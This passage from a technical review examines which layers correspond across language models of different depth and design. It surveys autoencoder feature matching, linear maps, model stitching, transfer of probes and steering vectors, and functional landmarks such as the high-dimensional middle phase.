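In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this method on Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24. They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, which gave about 295,000 features in Pythia and 590,000 in Mamba. They then used a million tokens of web text to search all of Mamba's layers for the best match for each Pythia feature.

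The average best correlation was 0.74. Two control comparisons show how high it could reasonably have been.

| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of autoencoders for one Pythia model | Training of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | Also the model's random start and data order | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | Also the design | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 thus appears even when both dictionaries describe the same model. Changing the architecture lowers the score by only another 0.02. This gap slightly understates the effect of architecture, because Mamba's 24 layers offer twice as many candidate matches as a second Pythia does. The two models also share their training data, tokenizer and residual-stream width, so the result is weak evidence about models that differ in all of these.

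A feature in layer ℓ of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 2ℓ of Mamba. From Mamba to Pythia, the first five layers of Mamba matched mainly the first two of Pythia. Exact doubling would pair those two with only the first four layers of Mamba. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra layer to Mamba using more of its depth for simple features.

The match at 2ℓ is what relative depth predicts, but it may not be evidence against the nearly one-to-one match of early layers that Wolfram and Schein describe, because a Mamba layer may do only about half as much as a transformer layer. Each Pythia layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, while a Mamba layer does both jobs in one step. If each Pythia part and each Mamba layer counts as one step, both models are 24 steps deep, so all three rules give the same answer. The experiment is good evidence that layers correspond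 in order across designs, but a test of proportion would need two transformers of different depth.

Correlations were lower in Pythia's later layers. Pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple features, such as those for a single word, punctuation mark or digit. The best match for a more complex feature usually had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation even though both models represent the theme. The decline may therefore partly reflect more complex features in later layers rather than weaker agreement between those layers.

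### A bright middle instead of a diagonal

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) fixed a pair of layers, paired up their features, and tested whether the paired features' directions are arranged alike in both layers, much as Murphy and Brostow did for word directions. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the layer that holds a feature's partner.

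They compared every layer of Pythia-70M (6 layers) with every layer of Pythia-160M (12), Gemma 1 2B (18) with Gemma 2 2B (26), and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B (42). The procedure for each pair of layers goes like this:

1. Pair each feature of one layer with the feature of the other layer whose activity correlates with it most, over 22,500 to 30,000 tokens.
2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to spaces, punctuation or padding, and pairs whose five most activating tokens have no keyword in common.
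3. Drop pairs in which several features share one partner. About 20% of pairs usually remain.
4. Compare the two sets of directions with RSA and with SVCCA, which keeps the main directions of each set and measures how well linear combinations of one correlate with linear combinations of the other.
5. Repeat step 4 with random pairings to find the chance level.

Almost every pair of layers scored above chance, except those involving a model's first layer. The middle layers scored highest with each other. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B reached an SVCCA of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, though their RSA was only 0.195. Early layers scored much lower, and late layers somewhat lower. There was a slight match by depth near the top, where the last layer of Pythia-70M resembled the later layers of Pythia-160M more than it resembled the earlier ones.

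A clear diagonal requires early layers to score well with early layers, and here they didn't. Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers may have too little content to compare, that late features may be too specific, and that many features are spread over several layers, so one layer can resemble several in the other model. The score probably also contributes to the lack of a clear diagonal, because it depends on how many clean, nameable features each layer's dictionary contains. If middle layers have the most such features, they will score well with one another whether or not their depths match.

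The scores are also unstable. For one pair of Pythia layers, SVCCA rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues dropped the pairs with shared partners. When they trained two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia-70M, though with far less data than in the main comparison, matching layers averaged only 0.376. Small differences between neighbouring cells in such a matrix don't mean much. Layer 11 of one Gemma 2 model matched layer 21 of the other, while the best pair in *Semantic Convergence* was layers 14 and 19. Taken literally, these matches would put the layers out of order. More likely, scores in the middle of the matrix are nearly equal, and which cell is highest is largely accidental.

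The method can distinguish layers by depth when the models are similar enough. Lan and colleagues compared layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B with the same layers of its instruction-tuned version, and RSA was low except between layers with the same number. They also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a copy in which they had randomised all the weights except the embeddings. Hardly any features paired up and the scores were very low, so the similarity between trained models doesn't come from the text alone.

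### Features that last, and partners that depend on the search

The residual stream carries a feature forward until a later layer removes or changes it. Suppose a feature for French text lasts from layer 3 to layer 9 in a 12-layer model and from layer 6 to layer 18 in a 24-layer model. Autoencoders trained on every layer will find it seven times in the first model and thirteen times in the second. All these copies are active on the same French passages, so they correlate about equally well with one another. Small random differences in training then determine which copies match best, and the feature adds a broad block to the matrix instead of a diagonal.

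The diagonal between Pythia and Mamba suggests that this blurring is limited, either because many features last only a few layers or because they change from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues don't report how many layers a typical feature lasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread around the diagonal comes from features that persist. Comparing the first layer at which a feature appears in each model would show the correspondence more precisely, because a feature that lasts many layers would count only once.

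Taking the best partner is also greedy matching, so it has the same risk of hubs as matching whole layers. A layer whose dictionary contains many simple features could supply the best partners for features at many different depths. Rare features are also a problem, because two features that are active only on the same single token correlate perfectly.

Keeping only pairs in which each feature is the other's best partner makes the matches more reliable. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.77 for best partners and 0.87 for mutual best partners between two dictionaries for one Qwen 3 model. But requiring unique partners discards real matches when one dictionary splits a concept across several features and the other uses one. For example, one of the paper's dictionaries had two features for the word "United".

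### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary for several models removes the need to search for matching features. Ognev and colleagues did this for Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own maps into and out of a shared list of 32,768 features. Because the tokenizers differ, the researchers grouped each model's tokens so that corresponding groups covered the same text, then used each model's activation on the last token of its group.

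With separate dictionaries, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in another model was 0.45. This is far below the average of 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba, perhaps because those two models share their training data. Another possible reason is that Ognev and colleagues searched only one late layer per model, and Wang and colleagues found that late features correlate least. With the shared dictionary, the median correlation between models was 0.79. Of the 128 most active features kept for each token in each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four models.

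This agreement comes partly from training, which rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another model's features. When Ognev and colleagues removed that reward in a smaller run, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The results show that one list of features can describe all four models well, but not that each model would yield the same list independently.

These results are less informative about where shared features sit, because Ognev and colleagues read every model at about 85% of its depth. In an earlier run they also tried layers about halfway up, where features from one model explained 65% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 60% at the later depth. This fits Lan and colleagues' finding that middle layers have the most in common, but the difference is small and the comparison covers only two depths.

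Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, took activations from halfway through Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 and Falcon models and mapped them into a common space before training one dictionary on it. On the same text, two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 most active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (shared features divided by all features in either set). An OLMo model that they connected after training the dictionary did equally well. However, they had first excluded models whose activations did not map well onto Llama's, so the figure describes models already known to be compatible.

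One part of their work mixed depths. They connected layer 20 of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 7B to the common space because a tool that describes activations in words already existed for that layer. They then translated activations from halfway through the other models into that layer and ran the tool on them. A classifier identified the type of text from the resulting descriptions in 85% to 94% of cases, compared with 95% for Qwen 2.5's own activations. Translating across a gap of 21 percentage points in relative depth evidently lost little of this kind of information, so good results at equal relative depth are weak evidence that layers at equal relative depth correspond best.

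*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likewise fixes the depth in advance, training joint dictionaries on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to look for differences between the models. A dictionary trained on every layer of both models would be more informative about depth. It would show how strong each feature is at each layer of Llama and Qwen, and comparing where features begin, peak and end in the two models would show directly how their layers correspond.

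## Carrying activations from one model into another

The comparisons so far only measure how similar two layers are. A stricter test is to compute a second model's activations from the first's. An even stricter test is to insert the computed activations into the second model and check whether it still works.

### A linear map for every pair of layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same work over more steps. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. That makes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps, and training them took about 80 GPU-days. The error for each pair of layers is

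‖h_ℓ − f(h_m)‖ / ‖h_ℓ‖,

where h_m is the small model's activation at layer m, h_ℓ is the large model's activation at layer ℓ, and f is the map for that pair. An error of 0 is perfect, and always predicting a vector of zeros gives an error of 1.

Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth in the small and large models mapped to each other best. This suggests that the large model does not use its extra layers for something new. If it did, only about 28 of its 48 layers should be predictable from layers of the small model.

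This result distinguishes between the candidate rules better than Wolfram and Schein's band does. Layer 14 of the small model corresponds to layer 24 of the large one by relative depth, to layer 14 counting from the bottom, and to layer 34 counting from the top. But Csordás and colleagues judged the pattern from a heatmap and did not list the best match for each layer, so they could have missed a moderate bend in the line.

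The errors are easier to compare within a row of the heatmap than between rows. If all activations at a layer share a large constant part, a map can predict that part without using anything specific to the text. For example, if the constant part makes up 90% of the average squared length, always predicting the average activation gives an error of about √0.1, or 0.32. Some layers of the large model may therefore be easier to predict than others just because their constant part is larger. This helps all 28 maps into a given layer equally, so ranking them is still informative.

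The experiment covers only one pair of models, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, and the two share a family and a tokenizer. The shared tokenizer partly fixes both ends of the diagonal, because the first layers receive the same tokens and the last layers predict the same next token. The middle is the informative part, because nothing there forces the match to follow a straight line. Some of the pattern there could still reflect a coarse split between lower and upper layers, since Csordás and colleagues found elsewhere that layers start behaving differently about halfway up.

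An accurate linear map also doesn't show that the two models did the same computation. One model might work out a weekday by counting forward from a known date while another recalls it directly. Both would represent the same weekday, and a map between their activations could be perfect. A map can also miss the results of new computation if those results account for little of the variance in the activations. The larger model predicts text better, so its activations must differ in some useful way that a low average error doesn't reveal.

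### Stitching two models together

Model stitching tests whether a second model can use the mapped activations. The lower layers of model A process the text, a small trained connector converts their output, and the upper layers of model B use the result to predict text. If the combined model predicts well, the converted activations must contain most of the information B's upper layers require. Stitching can therefore detect the loss of information that geometric scores miss, such as the distinction between singular and plural.

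The connector has to be simple. With enough training, a 20-layer network joining layer 1 of A to the second-to-last layer of B could learn to do everything the skipped layers do, so its success wouldn't show that the two layers correspond. An affine connector, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, can't do this. It has no nonlinear step, and between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium it has about 790,000 parameters, roughly a sixteenth as many as one GPT-2 medium layer.

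Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine connectors between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They trained one map up and one map down together, on web text, to minimise the sum of two kinds of error:

- the error in predicting each model's activations from the other's
- the error left after mapping an activation to the other model and back again.

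The connectors were not trained to predict the next token. This makes success more convincing, because training could not have optimized them to produce some unusual input that happens to make B's upper layers perform well.

To choose the layers, Chen and colleagues fixed one in the smaller model, compared it with every layer of the larger model using SVCCA, and took the layer that scored highest. Lan and colleagues used the same correlation measure.

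| Layer of the smaller model | Chosen layer of the larger model | Same count from the bottom | Same relative depth | Same count from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 of 6 | Pythia-160M, 4 of 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 of 12 | GPT-2 medium, 10 of 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 of 26 | Gemma 2 9B, 33 of 42 | 20 | 32 | 36 |

The two matches from halfway up the smaller model lie below proportional depth in the larger model, as does the match between layers 14 and 19 of the Gemma 2 models in *Semantic Convergence*. The match from three quarters of the way up is almost exactly proportional. Together, the matches fit a stretch that is uneven in the lower half and evens out by the top. But these are only three pairs, and Chen and colleagues computed the scores on a small sample of text.

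### How well the stitched models predict

Chen and colleagues measured the loss of each stitched model, which is the average negative log-probability it assigns to the actual next token, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
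| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

In the most impressive result, the lower half of GPT-2 small, joined to the upper part of GPT-2 medium, predicts text as well as the whole of GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, but that is too favorable a description for Gemma. Putting the smaller Gemma below the larger one raises the loss by 0.92 compared with the larger model alone, so the probability given to the correct token falls, on a typical token, to about 40% of what it was.

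The smaller model's narrower residual stream explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues mapped the larger Gemma's activations down to the smaller width and back up, the loss was 2.66, so the reduction in width adds about 0.30 to the loss. Most of the remaining 0.62 probably arises because the smaller model's activations lack information that the larger model's upper layers use, or hold it in a form that an affine map can't extract.

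Chen and colleagues tried only these layers, so their success doesn't show that these are the best ones to stitch. Layer 5 or 6 of Pythia-160M might have worked as well as layer 4.

### Moving probes, features and directions

A fitted map can also carry tools, such as steering vectors, from one model to another. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's output when added to its activations. We can get one for German by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average activation on German text. An affine map sends an activation h to hP + b. It adds the same b to both averages, so b cancels in the subtraction and the steering vector v becomes vP.

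Using model A's probe on model B requires the reverse map, from B to A. We map B's activation h into A's space, h ↦ hP′ + b′, and then multiply by the probe's weights w. This gives hP′w plus a constant, so the probe's weights for B are P′w. Transferring a steering vector and transferring a probe therefore test different maps, and one can work well when the other doesn't. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same two rules to carry directions between models.

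Chen and colleagues found that a probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations did about as well on Pythia-160M as one trained directly on that model's activations, averaged over eight classification tasks. Sparse autoencoders transferred less well. One trained on the smaller of two Gemma models left 21% of the variance unexplained in that model and 42% in the larger one. Even so, for the Pythia pair, starting from the transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to train the larger model's autoencoder to high accuracy by 30% to 50%.

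For steering, they tried to make the Gemma models answer in another language on 163 prompts that did not ask for one.

| Language | Smaller model, own vector | Smaller model, vector from larger | Larger model, own vector | Larger model, vector from smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
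| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these vectors passed between the same two layers, so the layer match can't explain why German transferred and Greek mostly failed. Transfer worked better for languages common in OpenWebText, the collection Chen and colleagues used to fit the maps. OpenWebText probably contains too little Greek and Latvian text to fit the maps accurately for those languages' directions. Someone whose probe fails to transfer should therefore check the texts used for fitting before concluding that the layers don't correspond.

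Another difficulty is that a model's own vector is not always the best that can be found for it. In the French row, the transferred vector worked much better in the larger model than that model's own. Such a result may only mean that the method used to find the model's own vector worked badly.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether individual features kept their function after transfer. In GPT-2 small, they found a feature that makes a later attention head put most of its attention on the first token instead of the rest of the text. The transferred feature did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, which suggests that some of the components after the two layers also match. But it also had the opposite effect on attention in GPT-2 medium, which they could not explain.

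### Word directions carried between developers

Murphy and Brostow used their word directions, each of which promotes one word, to test steering across model families. Words that two models share serve as matched pairs for fitting a map. They used 17 models from five families, which gave 56 directed pairs of similar size. For each pair, the test goes like this:

1. Compute both models' word directions at the same relative depth, either 53% or 87%.
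2. Put the directions for 6,000 words into tables X and Y, one row per word, and subtract each table's average row. Find the rotation Q that brings XQ closest to Y. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then Q = UVᵀ.
3. Rotate the direction for a word left out of the fitting and add it to the second model's activations while that model reads ordinary text.
4. Record how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words change, and correlate these changes with the ones produced by the second model's own direction for the same word.

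The last step tests the side effects of steering. Steering towards "violin" should also raise "cello" more than "gravel", and the amounts should be similar whichever model the direction came from. The table gives the average correlations over 300 held-out words.

| Map | 53% depth | 87% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, with each model's axes rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

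A rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs scored no higher than zero, while the rotation fitted on the correct pairs reached 92% of the best linear map's score at both depths. This is a ratio of correlations, so it doesn't mean that the rotated directions had 92% of the intended effect. A simpler test was whether the chosen word became the most strongly promoted of 2,500 candidates. At 53% depth, the rotation passed this test in 95.5% of cases and the linear map in 91.7%. The second model's own directions passed in 98.2%.

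Because a rotation can't stretch or shear the directions to make them fit, its success implies that the two models already arrange their words in much the same way. Most of what the linear map adds comes from rescaling each model's own axes, as the middle row of the table shows.

Part of this agreement comes from the vocabulary and doesn't depend on the layers in between. When Murphy and Brostow mapped the models' unembedding directions instead, the best linear map scored 0.68 at both depths. In lower layers, at 20% to 33% of total depth, that score fell to between 0.44 and 0.48, but linear maps between the layers' own word directions reached 0.85 to 0.86. Directions in these layers transfer about as well as those in the middle, although the layers' CKA is lower.

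The transfer also works for directions that don't stand for single words, but less strongly. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on word activations and used them to carry directions for seven behavioural traits between instruction-tuned models. On average, the transferred directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

Murphy and Brostow used unequal depths only between language models and image classifiers. Directions from 87% of the way up a language model steered classifiers at 73%, and directions from 73% of the way up a classifier steered language models at 53%. Steering had an effect of the intended sign for all 437 pairs, but the effect was only about a fifth as large as with the receiving model's own directions. Some transfer between unequal depths is evidently possible, even when the models are very different.

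### Smaller effects and failures

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple linear maps can carry steering vectors between language models, though other results are less encouraging.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Agarwal moved concept directions between five models, in all 20 ordered pairs. The transferred directions had the desired effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the receiving model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage over the model's own directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Those directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so the test can't distinguish well between good and poor transfers. Agarwal also chose the best steering strength for each pair, which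 tends to inflate the results.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried to transfer the content of a whole question instead of a single concept. He trained a nonlinear network to map activations halfway up one model to activations halfway up another. For new questions, the mapped activation was closer to the correct activation than to any of 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. This held for all three pairs he tried among the next-token predictors Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. With the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, accuracy was exactly at chance.

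He then inserted the mapped activation into the receiving model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and had the model generate 25 tokens. For Qwen to Phi, the generated text was closest to the original question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the activation for a different question. For both pairs with Mistral as the receiver, inserting the original question's activation produced text closest to that question in none of the 30 trials.

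Even the successful pair is weak evidence. The corrected p-value of 0.047 assumes that all 30 trials are independent, but they were ten questions run with three random seeds each. If the seven successes came from only three or four questions, the result would be much less certain.

The failures with Mistral show that a map can identify the right activation without producing one that the receiving model can use. Picking one question out of 20 requires only rough information about its topic. The receiving model has to continue from the exact vector, and its other tokens still carry no information about the question. We can't tell whether the choice of layer also contributed to the failures, because Cárdenas Piepereit tried only the middle of each model.

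### Which studies could have favoured another depth

If activations transfer successfully between layers at equal relative depth, that is evidence that the layers share usable information. Evidence that they correspond best requires testing other layer pairs as well.

| Study | Layer pairing | Could another depth have won? |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Every layer with every layer | Yes |
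| Sudakov and colleagues | Learned weights over all layers, compared with fixed rules | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One layer fixed, its partner chosen by SVCCA | Yes, but only before stitching |
| Huang and colleagues | Tuned as a setting of the method | Yes |
| Murphy and Brostow | Equal relative depth, at 53% and 87% | No |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Middle with middle | No |

The last two rows are examples of a common practice, fixing the target layer in advance at the source layer's relative depth. *VERS* (2026) does the same, at a depth of about 70%, to carry steering directions into larger reasoning models. Such studies add evidence that equal relative depth is good enough for many purposes, but even many successes can't show whether a slightly lower or higher layer would work better.

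According to Sudakov and colleagues, Huang and colleagues fit a map for individual layer pairs and tune which pair to use. Tuning can select a layer at another depth, but the best pair may be specific to one concept, so it is less informative than a full table of scores.

The studies that searched more widely found fairly consistently that layers correspond at similar relative depths. Csordás and colleagues found a straight diagonal. Chen and colleagues found one proportional match and two somewhat below proportion. Sudakov and colleagues found weights near the diagonal that curved away from it when the models' depths differed. Sudakov and colleagues' learned maps outperformed relative-depth matching by the most when the two models came from different families, which suggests that matching by relative depth is more reliable within a family.

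Sudakov and colleagues' maps performed much worse when restricted to the single most heavily weighted layer. This result is weaker evidence for a true many-to-many correspondence than it seems. Their method uses one shared map between the two models' spaces for all layers, so mixing layers may partly make up for the lack of a separate map for each pair of layers. Averaging neighbouring layers can also reduce noise, as it probably did for Shah and Khosla.

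The exact layer may matter less than these comparisons suggest if the goal is only to move a probe. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect wrong trivia answers and measured their performance by AUC. This is the chance that a probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
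|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer map | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Equal relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Same count from the top | 0.647 | 0.634 | Not applicable |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

The differences are small, probably because a probe reads a single direction, and a map can preserve that direction while getting most of the others wrong. Optimal transport, in the last row, reconstructed whole activations very poorly. Its output was closest to the activation for the correct prompt only 3% to 4% of the time, compared with about 70% for equal relative depth, yet its probes were nearly as accurate. Successful probe transfer is therefore weak evidence about which layers match.

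The two fixed rules also often choose nearby layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so the rules' choices differ by at most about six layers. A pair of models with 32 and 80 layers would be a much harder test, because the choices could differ by more than 40. A decisive version of that test would use models from different developers, stitch every layer of one to every layer of the other, and measure the loss for each pairing. Until someone does that, the practical approach is to fit maps to several layers around equal relative depth, including some lower ones when the probe comes from the lower half of a shallower model, and keep the layer that works best on new texts.

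## What layers do at each depth

Two layers might also correspond because they do the same job. According to a common account, shallow layers handle words and grammar while deep layers handle more abstract content. If this holds for every model, we can check whether the shifts from one kind of work to the next occur at the same relative depth in a 28-layer model and an 80-layer one.

Researchers look for these landmarks in four main ways:

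- They train a probe on each layer's activations and see where it best detects, say, a word's part of speech.
- They skip a layer, or swap it with its neighbour, and measure how much the output changes.
- They apply the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations, as if the model ended there. This method, the logit lens, gives a next-token prediction at every depth.
- They estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the activations really vary.

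### Words and grammar

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) provide the best-known support for the common account in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained probes on BERT for eight labelling tasks and let each probe use a weighted mix of all the layers. The probes for parts of speech drew on the lowest layers, followed by those for phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The probe for each task drew on layers at about the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, a pattern they called a stretching effect. This was early evidence for proportional matching, though only within one family.

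Where a task seems to happen depends a lot on the measure. When Tenney and colleagues added BERT's 24 layers one at a time, many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, yet the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that shallow cues are enough for easy cases in the early layers, while hard cases need more layers. Two studies using different measures could therefore place the same task ten layers apart in the same model, so a comparison between models has to use the same measure for all of them.

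The order also holds only on average. In a sentence saying that a player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to the sports team only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked, which is usually the later step.

More recent work places grammar in later layers than the common account does. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that 56 probing studies most often located the strongest grammatical information in the middle layers, though studies differ on where "middle" ends. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used linear geometric methods and partly confirmed that grammar is encoded in earlier layers than meaning.

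The first layers seem to assemble words from their pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B handles English words that its tokenizer splits. Most of the assembly happened in layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one and the feed-forward network combines it with that piece's own vector.

A long-standing objection to probing is that the probe may learn the task instead of finding information the model already uses. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) avoid probes by comparing the lengths and directions of token vectors. In early layers, vectors that point the same way as a function word such as "the" tend to be short. This property's correlation with word type (function or content) reached 0.8 in early layers and declined with depth. The pattern appeared in BERT, GPT-2,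 Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2.

This is good evidence that different families separate function words from content words early, but weak evidence that early layers handle grammar, because a model can tell "the" from "dog" without analysing the sentence. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn erased the vectors of function words in BERT's early layers, which cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but did not harm sentiment classification. Sentiment depends mostly on content words, so erasing function words might not harm its classification at any depth.

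### A high-dimensional phase in the middle

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for a geometric landmark by estimating intrinsic dimension from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number within a given distance grows as that distance to the power d. The 2k-th nearest neighbour is then about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th, which is 1.41 times in two dimensions and 1.07 times in ten. Measuring this ratio gives d.

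They applied the method to the last token of 20-token texts in five models from different developers, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer. The dimension was in the tens in most layers but rose to a clear peak. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. Shuffling the words shrank the peak. Untrained models had no peak, so the phase must come from learning. Wolfram and Schein's diagonals lack this comparison with untrained models.

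The information in the layers also changes during this phase. Probes for text length and for the presence of particular words got worse, while probes for scrambled word order and implausible meaning approached their best performance. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers also levelled off in this phase.

OPT 6.7B, the fifth model, is the most informative for layer matching. It also has 32 layers, but its high-dimensional phase ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When two models have the same number of layers, all three fixed rules match each layer to the same-numbered layer in the other model, so they are off by about ten layers for the start of OPT's phase.

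The geometry is consistent with the landmark here. Cheng and colleagues found each text's nearest neighbour in one model and averaged those neighbours' ranks in the other. They scaled the average so that 0 means the first model's neighbours predict the second's perfectly and 1 means they don't predict them at all. Pairs of layers from two models' high-dimensional phases consistently fell in regions with many scores below 0.1, even when one model was OPT. This threshold is lenient, since it corresponds to an average rank of 500 among 10,000 texts, and some pairs outside the phases also scored below it. Still, OPT's layers seem to match those of other models in the same order but at quite different depths.

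The earlier the phase started, the better the model tended to predict text. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, the rank correlation between the starting layer and the average next-token surprisal was 0.65. If this holds generally, a layer of a weak model should tend to match a layer at a shallower relative depth in a strong one. But the comparison covered only five models, and OPT's late start could account for much of the correlation.

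### Why abstraction does not rise to the end

Layers don't seem to become steadily more abstract with depth, because the last layer is usually not the best one for tasks that depend on a text's overall meaning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including transformers and Mamba, on 32 such tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

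Jalouzot and colleagues found that the last layers of many model families have linguistic profiles like those of the first. This is probably because the last layers represent specific words again, since the model has to output one. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that probes for particular words improved again after the high-dimensional phase. A measure of how concrete a layer's content is will therefore often give two candidate matches, one near each end of the model.

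Skean and colleagues also report that the middle layers of Pythia are unusually compressed, which seems to contradict a peak in dimension at similar depths. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Skean and colleagues measured how evenly variance is spread over directions among the tokens of a single text. One very long vector, such as the first token's in many transformers, would account for most of that variance and make the text look compressed. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts and looked only at near neighbours. Mamba's flatter curve fits this explanation because Mamba has no attention, though Skean and colleagues attribute the compression to next-token training.

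### Skipping and swapping layers

Probes find information that a layer contains, whether or not the model uses it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, instead deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. These changes preserved 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, except at the ends. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2. From these and other measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they propose four stages:

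1. The first layers join word pieces and nearby words, with attention going disproportionately to the previous few tokens.
2. Up to about halfway, layers build features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction.
3. After that, neurons that promote particular next tokens become common, reaching their highest density at around 85% of total depth.
4. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

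Lad and colleagues say that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers also did less harm than deleting one, so their exact order evidently matters little. Functional tests can therefore match a middle layer in one model to a region of middle layers in another, but probably not to an exact layer.

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, and the cosine similarity between the update and the stream. Near the middle of the model, the relative size dropped sharply, especially for attention. The cosine also went from mostly negative to positive, which suggests that layers stop erasing existing content and start strengthening it. Some decline in relative size is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it, but that wouldn't explain a sudden drop or the cosine's change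 of sign.

They then skipped each layer for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. The second-half layers did matter for predicting the next token, so they seem to refine the current prediction without producing much that later tokens use. The logit lens also began to agree with the final output around the middle layers.

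The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, with 32 and 126 layers, showed similar changes. So did Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers mostly added information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens. The model began combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. The lower halves of models can thus differ even within one family. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems.

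### Whether hard problems move the landmarks

A single layer map can work for all prompts only if its landmarks stay at the same depth when the prompt changes. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions that need more reasoning steps.

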